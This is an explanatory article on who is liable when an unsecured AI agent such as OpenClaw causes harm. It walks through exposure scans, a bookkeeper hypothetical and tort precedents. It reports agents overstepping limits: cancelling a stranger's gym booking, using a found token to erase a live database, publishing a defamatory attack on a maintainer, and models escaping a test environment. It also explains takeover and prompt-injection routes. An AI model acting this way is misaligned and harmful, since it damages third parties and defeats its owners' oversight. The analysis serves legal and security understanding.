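# Who answers for an AI agent's harmful act when its owner left it unsecured

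## What an unsecured agent is and how it can harm others

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks in several steps, without a person approving each step. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can send emails, pay invoices and change files. To do this, it needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let it act as its owner. An owner who leaves an agent open to strangers, or running with wide powers and no supervision, can cause losses to people who have never heard of it. They will want compensation, and may seek it from the owner, the company that supplied the running service or the makers of the software. Most such claims fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law.

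Much of the evidence on unsecured agents concerns OpenClaw, a free personal agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Anyone may copy and change its code. It spread in the last week of January 2026, when its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. According to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, it can read email, manage calendars and run commands on its owner's computer, and it receives instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack.

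### How an agent comes to act in its owner's name

The owner types a request into a messaging app. A background program, which OpenClaw's developers call the gateway, passes the request to an AI model along with notes from earlier sessions. The model replies with the next step, such as opening a mailbox or running a command. The gateway performs that step with the owner's credentials and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The owner may see only the request and the final answer. The gateway also serves a control page, a web page where the owner can change settings and give orders directly.

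An outside service, such as a bank's website or a shared database, carries out a request if it comes with a valid credential and records it under the owner's account, whether the owner, the agent or an intruder started it. The gateway likewise accepts orders from anyone with the right credential. According to *Network exposure*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, anyone who presents the gateway's shared token or password gets full operator powers, and the agent treats that person's instructions as the owner's. So a stranger who gets past the gateway's login has in effect got past the login of every service connected to it. *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, adds that such misuse can blend into normal activity because the agent's actions look legitimate. Jeremy Turner, who runs the company's threat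 research, compares installing an agent to hiring somebody and giving them access to whatever is on the machine.

Li, an actuary, regards it as a settled legal principle that agents are tools, not legal persons, and that their actions belong to their owners. He cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who place responsibility on the people or companies behind the software. This principle rules out suing the agent, but it is less help in deciding which human is responsible. When an intruder has used the agent, the intruder, not the owner, intended the harm, and a database log bearing the owner's name proves only whose credential someone used.

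### Owner, deployer, developer

The owner is the person or firm that runs the agent for its own purposes and gives the agent its credentials; in much of the technical literature, the term is "user". The deployer is a business that puts the agent into service for others, for example by hosting a preconfigured version, or an employer that has the agent work for the firm. The developer is whoever makes the model or the agent software. The model and the software often have different developers. For example, the OpenClaw project writes the agent software, while the model usually comes from an AI company.

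One party can hold two of these positions. An accountancy firm that sets up an agent for its own staff is both owner and deployer. A hosting company that rewrites part of an agent's code before selling access to the agent is a deployer and also a developer of the part it rewrote. When a hobbyist installs OpenClaw on a laptop, there is no deployer, so an injured stranger has one fewer party to sue.

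### What "unsecured" covers

An agent is unsecured if outsiders can reach or steer it, or if it has powers without reasonable limits or supervision. The term describes the agent's condition, whoever is at fault for it. Four failings cause most cases.

The most visible security gap is a control page open to the internet. OpenClaw's docs describe the web interface as for local use only and warn owners against putting it on the public internet.

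Missed updates matter more for OpenClaw than for most software because researchers have found flaws in it so quickly. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), the fullest tally, lists 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day.

Researchers filed 150 of them from 17 to 28 February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the previous batch.

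The third failing is excessive permissions. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that investigated OpenClaw in February, described single agents with access to the whole file system, stored credentials and the network, with no boundaries between them. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined user complaints in 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 521 weaknesses it records, 35.3% concern access, a category that covers exposed interfaces and broad permissions. The sample includes only what people notice and report, so this share does not measure how common the fault is.

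The last weakness is the lack of an approval step for high-risk acts such as deleting files or sending data out. Sources conflict on whether OpenClaw requires approval. MITRE found that destructive operations needed none. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a code review friendly to the project, reports that running a tool needs human confirmation by default. MITRE's own account of one flaw describes an attacker switching confirmation off, so at least some installations had it. In a lawsuit, the settings on the particular machine would determine whether approval was required.

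### How many agents were exposed

Security companies find these agents by scanning the internet for pages that look like OpenClaw's control page. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 21,639 such pages on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for pages with "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" in the title. Both names were already out of date, so the search missed pages under the newest name.

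Nine days later, SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* also began with page titles and found 24,034 installations. Matching the small icon that a browser shows beside the page's name raised the total to 40,214. Of these, 23,505 showed an active control page. The OpenClaw title appeared on 22% of the active pages, so a search on the two older names would miss roughly that share. The paper also listed 28,663 separate internet addresses, so the number of owners was probably well below 40,214.

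The figure of more than 135,000 followed within days. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported it on 12 February as a sharp jump from counts published the same day, but gave no method for it. SecurityScorecard's public dashboard refreshes every fifteen minutes, and Penligent, a security company, cites a report that the dashboard's count later passed 220,000. New installations explain some of that growth. A running total that still included machines that had gone offline would also rise, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two.

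Later counts are lower. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) found 63,070 in Censys's database on 31 March, counting only machines that had answered within the previous day or so. CyberDesserts described this as a fall of 53% from February's peak, but the two numbers come from different companies with different methods. Censys's own count a week later was 85,478, according to *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). The most recent figure, more than 54,000, comes from a Censys report with data up to July, cited in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a claim of over 500,000 for late March, but this is more than five times Censys's highest count, so it is hard to give it much weight. The Censys numbers are consistent with between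 50,000 and 90,000 exposed control pages at a time from spring to summer 2026.

An exposed page is one that a stranger can load but not necessarily use. Censys noted that most of the pages it found still required a token, and Sabin cautions that the July data do not establish that the installations were vulnerable. Scans also cannot detect two of the four failings, because nobody can tell from outside what permissions an agent has or whether it asks before deleting things.

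### Open by default, or opened by the owner?

If the software is open to the internet by default, an owner who changed nothing looks less careless, and the developer may face a claim that the product was defective. SecurityScorecard wrote that OpenClaw accepts connections from every network "out of the box", and Constantinescu repeated it. But Censys wrote that the program listens only on the owner's own machine by default.

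According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway on a regular installation accepts connections only from the same computer, while the gateway in a container image accepts them from outside. A container image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run, and hosting companies commonly use them. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* checked the code of a version from early February, found the same difference, and concluded that SecurityScorecard had mistaken the container setting for the general one. A container can be reached from the internet only if the machine running it lets traffic through. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a gateway open to other machines also won't start unless the owner has set up a login.

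Some doubt remains about older copies. The project tightened that login check on 26 January 2026, and 78% of the active pages in SecurityScorecard's scan still had one of OpenClaw's earlier names. For current versions, it is fairly clear that someone who installed OpenClaw the usual way had to change something to put its control page on the internet, but someone who used a container, or bought the agent from a host that used one, may have changed nothing.

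### Three routes to harm

In a takeover, a stranger gains control of the agent. MITRE records that in January a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages, read credentials for connected services and gave an agent orders through its chat window. The intruder gets whatever the agent had. SecurityScorecard's list includes saved passwords, private files, logged-in browser sessions and the ability to send messages as the owner.

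A misled agent stays under its owner's control but follows harmful instructions that someone has planted in material it reads, such as a web page, an email or an add-on. This attack is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the owner's request and the material as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell the owner's instructions from the material it was given to read.

The third route is the own-initiative act, a harmful step that the agent takes to complete its task without anyone ordering it. Li reports that an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes another that reportedly broke into a gym's booking system and removed someone from a waiting list. SecurityScorecard holds that the immediate risk is access, not autonomy, but its evidence comes from internet scans, which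 can detect only access.

Taking over an unsecured agent is like stealing a gun. The owner has left something dangerous where a stranger can get it, and the stranger alone decides what harm to do. Unlike a gun thief, however, the intruder carries nothing away, the owner may notice nothing for weeks, and the agent gives the intruder access to accounts they could not otherwise have entered. The comparison fits a misled agent less well, because nobody takes control of the agent. It does the damage in the course of its owner's work, like a clerk who pays a forged invoice. The comparison does not fit an agent that acts on its own initiative, because no outsider is involved.

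The first two can overlap, because misleading an agent can be a way to take it over. In a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer, which MITRE summarises, text on a web page misled an agent into storing lasting instructions that let an attacker send it new commands.

### The bookkeeper's agent

A self-employed bookkeeper buys a preconfigured agent from a hosting company. She is the owner and the hosting company is the deployer. The agent software comes from an open-source project and the model from an AI company, so there are two developers. She gives the agent the credentials for her email, payments and server, leaves its control page open to the internet and skips the updates.

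One of the bookkeeper's clients buys stock from a wholesaler. The wholesaler has no contract with her, but it has given her a login to its shared order records so that she can match deliveries to invoices. The login lets her delete records as well as read them, and she has passed it to the agent. The agent erases the records, which costs the wholesaler $200,000.

Suppose first that a stranger took over the agent. The stranger found the control page, got in through a flaw that one of the skipped updates would have fixed, and ordered the agent to delete everything it could reach.

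Or suppose an emailed invoice misled the agent. The invoice contained a line of text, invisible to a human reader, stating that the order records were duplicates and needed clearing. The agent read the invoice as part of its normal work and cleared the records.

The third version involves no outsider. The bookkeeper asked the agent to resolve all mismatches before the end of the quarter. Some of the wholesaler's entries did not match her client's invoices, and the agent removed the mismatches by erasing the records.

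The owner's conduct and the wholesaler's loss are the same in all three versions, but her failings do not contribute equally. The open control page let the stranger in and played no part in the other two versions. The skipped updates also contributed to the takeover, and might have contributed to the version where the agent was misled if one of them had improved its handling of planted text. The agent's power to delete contributed to the loss in all three. An approval step could have stopped the agent when it was misled or acted on its own initiative, provided she read the request before agreeing to it, but an intruder with full control might have switched that step off.

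### What the wholesaler would have to prove

The usual claim is negligence, which has four elements in both American and English law. Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. Breach means that the defendant did not act as a reasonable person in the same position would have. Causation means that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to recognize. Damage means a loss of a kind the law compensates. This element is difficult for the wholesaler, because negligence law often does not compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer answers for an employee. The wholesaler would have to prove the wrong and the relationship, but not that the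 employer was careless. Under strict liability, it would have to prove only that the defendant's activity or product falls under the rule and caused the harm, not that anyone was careless.

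## Work out what happened and which route it took

In the bookkeeper example, the wholesaler starts with little more than an access log showing that someone used the bookkeeper's login to delete its order records. Before the wholesaler can prove causation, it has to find out whether a stranger took over the bookkeeper's agent, an invoice misled the agent, or the agent acted on its own.

### Six questions for the inquiry

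It makes sense to start at the damaged system and work back towards the people involved.

| Question | Records that answer it | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Whose credentials did the harmful request carry? | Access log of the damaged service, with account, time and internet address | The victim, or the company that hosts its data |
| Who could reach the agent? | Gateway settings, login history, software version, firewall rules | The owner or the hosting company |
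| What did the owner ask for? | Chat messages, standing instructions, scheduled tasks | The owner; the messaging company may have copies |
| What did the agent read? | Session transcript, and the original emails, web pages and add-ons | The owner or the hosting company; the model company, if it keeps what it receives |
| Which step departed from the task? | The agent's tool calls, in order and with times | The owner or the hosting company |
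| Who could have stopped it? | Permission settings, approval requests, alerts, the damaged service's own rules on deletion | The owner, hosting company, developer and victim each hold a part |

The first answer gives the wholesaler an account name, and so someone to ask, but does not show who gave the order. In early August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the software. Masnick (2026) adds in *Ninth Circuit*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, that the hard part is working out which person that is.

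The gateway's login history may show whether there was a takeover. If an unfamiliar address logged in to the control page minutes before the deletion, a takeover is likely. If the page was open but there is no sign of a login, that proves only that a stranger could have taken over.

If nobody broke in, investigators have to compare what the bookkeeper asked for with what the agent read. Her chat messages alone could mislead the court, because they would show a routine request followed by a deletion, which looks like the agent's own initiative. They would not show the hidden line in an invoice that caused the deletion. Investigators also need to establish the order of events, since text that the agent read after the deletion cannot have caused it.

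The last question can involve other parties. The hosting company may have supplied the agent with its control page open, or the developer may have left out an approval step. The wholesaler's own conduct is also relevant, because it gave an outside bookkeeper a login that could delete records.

### The interaction log as the main evidence

A good log kept by the agent could be enough to answer several of these questions. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts treat the "interaction log" as the main evidence. This is a complete, timestamped trace of the user's inputs, the agent's outputs, its tool calls, its intermediate reasoning and changes in the state of the system. A court would use the log to find the point where the agent's steps departed from the task the user had authorised. It would not need to establish what the user privately intended or what went on inside the model.

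The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared plans. People who act together fit their smaller plans to one another's and adjust as they go. Yao thinks agents only imitate this, but well enough for users to trust them and check less. The paper sorts interactions into three types and matches each to existing legal doctrines.

When a person uses an AI purely as a tool, as they would a search engine, they control every step and decide what to do with each result. The ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings then apply.

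In joint planning, the person usually sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. Under the legal control test, someone who directs how the work is done is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who orders only a result generally isn't. An owner who set a harmless goal would therefore tend to escape liability, which would move to the developer or deployer that let the agent take high-risk steps without limits.

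Joint planning also includes cases where the AI gives advice and a person acts on it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao applies professional malpractice to such cases, because a professional must check advice before acting on it, and negligent misrepresentation if the product hid how uncertain its answer was.

In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the user's goal with another without checking. Under the matching doctrine of "frolic and detour", an employer answers for an employee who strays a little from the job, but not for one who abandons it for private purposes. Yao concludes that the owner is not vicariously liable for an agent that drifts, and that the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

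To choose between the types, a court would take the single harmful step and put four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set a goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting an outsider, without confirmation?

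An unauthorised step that served the user's goal counts as joint planning. One that did not serve that goal, or that served a new aim the user never saw, counts as drift. The answer to the fourth question does not affect the type, but if it is yes, the agent should have asked first.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent erased the records on its own initiative. Deleting entries that do not match is still a way to resolve mismatches, though a terrible one, so this would be joint planning. An act the agent takes on its own initiative can therefore be either joint planning or drift, and the result for the developer depends on which it is.

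The scheme works less well for the other two routes. Yao tests it on four cases, none of which involves an intruder or planted text. If a stranger orders the deletion, the log contains a human goal and a short chain leading to the harm. Under a literal reading of the four questions, that would count as joint planning, with the stranger as the planner. A court therefore has to establish who gave the orders before it classifies the case. The invoice is even harder to classify. Its hidden line introduced an aim that the bookkeeper never saw, which suggests drift, but clearing supposed duplicates also looks like a means to the reconciliation she wanted.

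The contractor comparison also has a problem. A client can reasonably escape liability for a contractor's wrongs partly because the victim can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent. If the agent's owner also escapes liability, and the software is free and runs on a laptop, the victim may find no one able to pay. Yao accepts that the framework does not guarantee compensation and describes it as a proposal that nobody has yet tested against court outcomes.

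### When the log is missing, altered or in the developer's hands

Yao would require whoever controls the logging to keep records that reveal tampering. If the log is missing or selective, a court could treat that as evidence of a defective design. It could also assume that the lost record would have hurt the party responsible for it, or make that party disprove the claim.

Federal procedure helps claimants less. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it didn't take reasonable care. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The rule doesn't cover a log that nobody created, so the wholesaler would have to argue that an agent without proper logging is a defective product. State courts have their own rules on lost evidence.

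It also matters who controlled the log. When OpenClaw runs on a laptop, the log is on the owner's machine, and the project that wrote the logging code has no copy. If a hosting company runs the agent and deletes old sessions every week, the owner may never have had a chance to save them. A presumption against "the party that controlled the log" would fall on the owner in the first case and the hosting company in the second.

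An intruder with full control of an agent may be able to rewrite its log. Holding the altered log against the bookkeeper would penalise her for the intruder's tampering, although she may still have been careless to let the intruder in. It is better to compare the log with records on other machines, which would be harder for the intruder to change. Suppose the wholesaler's system recorded a deletion at 3:12 a.m., but the agent's log contains no matching tool call. Either someone edited the log, or someone copied the bookkeeper's password and used it without the agent. In the second case, the harm came from stolen credentials, so what the agent was likely to do is irrelevant.

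If only the developer has the log, the party with the most to lose controls the evidence. Yao acknowledges this conflict of interest. American procedure helps because a claimant can demand documents from the other side and subpoena them from outsiders. But the federal Stored Communications Act generally prevents email and messaging companies from giving a private claimant the contents of messages, so the claimant must get them from the account holder. A developer may also have only part of the record, particularly if the owner used models from several companies.

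### Takeovers leave the weakest public record

In most of the well-documented incidents of 2026, the agent acted on its own initiative, but that may not be the most common route. An owner whose agent does something strange often has the whole exchange in a chat window and may be happy to show it to a journalist, whereas owners may not know that anything happened if a stranger quietly used their agent.

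The best recent evidence of attempted takeovers comes from a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). An attack tool connected and sent the full instructions intended for a real model. The instructions were to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The model's owner would have paid for the computing while the attackers stayed anonymous.

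The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people or programs probing for a way in. This is good evidence that strangers look for exposed AI systems and have a use for them, but not that anyone suffered a loss, since the decoy had no real model behind it. The attackers mainly wanted a model to plan their break-ins, whereas the intruder in the bookkeeper example wanted the access that the bookkeeper's agent had to other people's records. Symantec could read the attackers' instructions because it had built the decoy to record them. An ordinary owner who left a server open might have no such record, and a company that the attackers then broke into would struggle to trace the attack to that server.

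None of the incidents below is known to involve planted instructions either. That may be because planted instructions seldom cause serious harm, or because nobody checked what the agents had read.

### When the harmful step served the owner's request

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported the case of Sebastian Heyneman, which Yao uses as an example. Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

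Yao classifies this as joint planning because the sponsorship was a means of getting to Davos, even though Heyneman had not authorised it. Whether the agent could bind Heyneman to the deal is a separate question of contract law. The record of the negotiation is the most useful evidence of what happened, and the businessman should have a copy. If he suggested the sponsorship and the agent accepted, he influenced the agent, but through an open offer rather than a hidden instruction.

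The Australian gym case began with a similarly harmless request. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that a man asked his agent to book a sold-out fitness class. The agent found a security flaw and used it to book classes months further ahead than the system normally allowed. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list.

The user was fourth in line for a gym reservation. According to Tiarsmith (2026), in *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation*, his agent was running on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude as its model. The agent told him that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. The cancellation went through, which moved him up to third. ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that when he asked the agent to reverse it, the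 agent answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back". He later had the agent draft an email telling the software provider about the flaw, then reviewed and sent it. A notice on the case from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, describes the removal as an action that the user "didn't explicitly approve" (ASD, 2026).

That description fits joint planning better than drift, since removing someone from a waiting list moves everyone behind them up. The timing of the two requests could matter a great deal to the user's own liability. If the chat shows that he already knew about the first workaround when he asked to move up the list, he had some warning of how the agent might do it. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer whom Tiarsmith quotes, thinks liability in Australia could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer or the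 operator of the faulty booking system. The other customer lost only a place in a queue, so this case is unlikely to settle who is liable.

The deletion of the database at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, did far more damage. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the incident. In late April, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found a token for PocketOS's cloud hosting account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were stored close enough to be erased too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the cloud platform did not ask anyone to confirm it.

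PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules that prohibited the deletion, but the token the agent found allowed it. Yao's third question, whether a step was within the agent's scope and permissions, therefore has two answers here. A court would need the text of the rules and a list of what each credential could do, and it would want to know who left the token in that file. Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, so the useful evidence concerns controls that should have been in place beforehand.

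Afterwards, the agent wrote what Brinsa calls a confession, listing the principles it had violated. This is poor evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it is true. The tool calls are a more reliable record of what the agent did.

Courts have reason to be careful with claims that an agent acted alone. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies have claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. Brinsa, who reports the remark, thinks the PocketOS incident complicates it, because that agent did break its instructions. Ferguson's view is not law, but checking the audit trail before accepting such a claim is sound practice.

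### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he closed a code contribution from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who can show that they understand each change. He describes what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. It then published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

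The first question of the inquiry could not be answered, because the agent had its own accounts and nobody knew who ran it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the episode to 11 February and lists both the operator and the model as unidentified. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh wrote that a person might have ordered the attack, or that it might have come from the agent's "soul document", a text file that describes the agent's personality and that the agent can edit.

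The owner came forward later that month but remained anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the owner called the project a social experiment and denied starting the post or reading it before publication. The agent ran on OpenClaw and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. Its personality file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech".

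The owner had also told the agent to blog frequently. When it reported comments on its code, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", according to the statement preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the owner did not explain why. The owner has since apologised, and the agent's GitHub account is no longer active.

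If the owner's statement is true, as Shambaugh believes, this was an own-initiative act. A court should want more evidence, because the owner had an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack. The agent could rewrite its personality file, which may have changed since the day of the post, so the court would need the version in use on 11 February. GitHub's records and the model companies' copies of the prompts could help test the owner's account, though each company would have only a fragment.

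Yao divides the episode into stages. Handing over the coding work was joint planning, and writing a personal attack shifted towards drift. Publishing it without review raises the question of whether the software should have required confirmation. Separating the stages is more useful than giving the whole incident one label, but it can draw attention away from the owner, who had told the agent not to ask before responding. That instruction may have overridden any approval step the software had.

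### When the developer runs the agent

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and attributed it to an autonomous agent system. OpenAI built and ran the models, so a claim over the intrusion would test the developer's own responsibility, with no careless private owner to share the blame.

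## Decide whether the owner was careless

Once the wholesaler knows how the harm happened, it has to prove duty, breach and causation against the bookkeeper. No leading case yet covers an owner who left an agent unsecured, so lawyers have to argue from older cases in which a stranger misused something its owner had left open. The closest cases involve cars and Wi-Fi connections.

### When people must guard against a stranger's wrongdoing

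Under American law, people generally have no duty to stop one stranger from harming another, so the default rule favours the bookkeeper. The exceptions appear in the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of case law. Judges often follow these summaries but do not have to.

Under § 302B of the Restatement (Second) (1965), an act or omission can be negligent if a person should realise that it creates an unreasonable risk of someone else deliberately causing harm, even by committing a crime. The official commentary limits this rule by saying that people may usually assume others will obey the criminal law. The exceptions include a person who has taken on a responsibility to protect the victim, and one whose own act exposes the victim to a high risk of crime.

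Under the broader § 19 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, conduct can lack reasonable care if it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. But § 19 only helps decide whether a person was careless, not whether they owed a duty. Under § 37, a person whose conduct did not create the risk usually owes no duty, unless they had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Both sections concern physical and emotional harm, so a wholesaler that has lost records can use them only by analogy.

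A lot therefore depends on whether the bookkeeper created the risk or merely failed to remove it. Her lawyer would say she forgot to lock a door, while the wholesaler's lawyer would say she gave the wholesaler's login to software and connected that software to the internet. The settings history could help a judge decide which description fits. An owner who changed OpenClaw's usual settings to open the control page helped create the risk, but one whose hosting company had already opened it may only have failed to close it.

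### Keys left in the car

In the D.C. Circuit's *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a public alley with the key in the ignition. Within two hours somebody drove it away and ran over the plaintiff. The court held that leaving the truck unlocked was negligent because it broke a local ordinance requiring drivers to lock unattended vehicles, which the judges read as a safety measure for people in the street. The thief's crime did not excuse the negligence, because the risk of someone meddling with the truck was the reason for locking it. The court overruled its own 1916 decision, which had excused an owner on similar facts because the thief's wrongdoing came between the owner's mistake and the injury. The judges added that without an ordinance, leaving a car unlocked might or might not be negligent.

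The Supreme Court of California reached the opposite result in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). Mary Stanley left her key in a car parked on a San Francisco street, and a thief drove the car into a motorcyclist. San Francisco had a locking ordinance too, but its text ruled out any use in civil cases. Justice Roger Traynor accepted that theft and bad driving were foreseeable, yet held that Stanley owed the motorcyclist no duty.

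Traynor's main argument compared Stanley with an owner who lends a car to a friend. The lender makes it certain that someone else will drive, yet isn't negligent unless there is reason to think the friend incompetent. Stanley created only a chance that someone else would drive. Traynor thought it wrong to hold her liable for the smaller risk, especially since a California statute capped a lender's liability and hers would have had no cap.

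Ten years later the same court found a duty in *Hergenrether v. East* (1964). Two roofing workers had parked a two-ton truck in the "skid row" of Redding, unlocked and with the key in the ignition. A thief drove it head-on into another vehicle. The judges relied on four circumstances together: the area attracted people with little respect for the law, many of them were drunk, the truck was to stay there all night, and it was harder to drive than a car and more dangerous.

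*Richards* is still the law in California. In *Murphy v. Pina* (2025), a man took a rental car's key from a rack inside his grandmother's locked body shop and later crashed the car. The California Court of Appeal held that his grandmother owed the injured passenger no duty. The court sorted the exceptions to *Richards* into two groups. The first covers owners who left keys in an unlocked car where theft was likely, or who did something that encouraged the public to tamper with the car. The second covers construction vehicles and similar vehicles, which are more dangerous than cars and attract more curiosity.

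The results in close cases are hard to reconcile. In 1976, a parking company that had lost 12 cars from its 68 lots in three years owed a duty. In 1993, Avis did not, although it knew about earlier thefts and left keys in returned cars for up to 45 minutes. According to FindLaw's summary of *Carrera v. Maurice J. Sopp & Son* (2009), a tow truck left with its key in a high-crime area fell within the exceptions.

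English law protects owners at least as much. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked near a pub with the key in the ignition, and a thief killed a cyclist while driving it. The Court of Appeal held that the company owed the cyclist no duty.

### Wi-Fi left open

The owner of an open Wi-Fi connection is closer to the bookkeeper's position in one respect, because the stranger takes nothing away and the owner may never notice. In the Northern District of California's *AF Holdings LLC v. Doe et al* (2012), a copyright owner alleged that someone had illegally downloaded its video through Josh Hatfield's home connection, and it sued Hatfield for negligence for leaving the connection unsecured. Judge Phyllis Hamilton dismissed the claim. She held that failing to secure a network was an omission and that Hatfield had no special relationship with the copyright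 owner that would require him to act.

She gave a second reason, that federal copyright law displaces a negligence claim of this kind. That would not help the bookkeeper, since nobody is suing her for copying anything. The first reason would help her if a court agreed that she had only failed to act.

Six years later, the Ninth Circuit decided *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzales* (2018). Thomas Gonzales ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors shared his internet connection. According to Project DISCO's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement*, the film company had sent 400 notices about illegal sharing to that address without getting an answer. The court still upheld the dismissal of the company's claim, holding that a person who does not police a connection has not contributed to infringement unless they intentionally encouraged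 it.

That is a rule of copyright law, so the case settles nothing about negligence. It is useful mainly because it shows the judges' worry about ordinary subscribers, which IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit finds no Copyright Infringement by Owner of Infringing IP Address* (2018) quotes. They feared that a duty to monitor would put at risk anyone who shares a connection with a roommate or doesn't know how to keep a neighbour off it. Many people who install an AI agent also don't know how to secure it.

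Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a stricter view in May 2010. Someone had used a man's Wi-Fi to share a song while he was on holiday. He had kept the router's factory security settings instead of choosing a long password. The court held that private owners must use the protection that was customary when they bought the router, but need not keep upgrading it. The man had to stop the misuse and was liable for the cost of the record company's warning letter, but not for damages.

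In *McFadden v Sony Music* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a shopkeeper who offered customers free, open Wi-Fi was not liable for damages. EU law on internet intermediaries protected him because he only transmitted other people's data. A national court could still order him to set a password and make users identify themselves to get it. Germany went further in 2017 and abolished most of the liability that a German court had recognised in 2010.

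So the courts in California and Germany differed less than it seems. Both refused to make the owner pay for the stranger's infringement, but the German court also required the owner to take a cheap precaution in future. Such an order would do little for the wholesaler, whose records are already gone.

### How an agent compares with a car or a router

These cases give the bookkeeper some good arguments. Her agent, like Stanley's parked car, harmed nobody until a criminal took control of it. No statute required her to secure it, and a judge may hesitate to demand technical skill from everyone who installs software.

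But Traynor's comparison with lending does not fit her case. An owner may lend a car to almost anyone, but she had no right to lend the wholesaler's login to a stranger. By leaving the agent open, she risked giving a stranger access that it would have been plainly wrong to give on purpose. The likely motives also differ, since a car thief usually wants the car and injures people by driving badly, while someone who breaks into an agent probably wants to misuse its access.

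The Wi-Fi cases differ from the bookkeeper's because an open connection gives a stranger internet access and some anonymity, which are also available in a café. The bookkeeper's agent let the stranger delete another firm's records, which would otherwise have required a separate break-in.

Several facts resemble the ones that mattered in Redding. The control page was open to the whole internet all night, and Symantec's decoy showed that strangers look for exposed AI systems. An agent is also a little like the bulldozer in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), which three drunk men started and could not control. In *Enders v. Apcoa, Inc* (1976), the California Court of Appeal quoted the reasoning from that case that people who start a bulldozer may be unable to stop it, and that the possible harm is enormous. The deletion at PocketOS also finished before anyone could step in.

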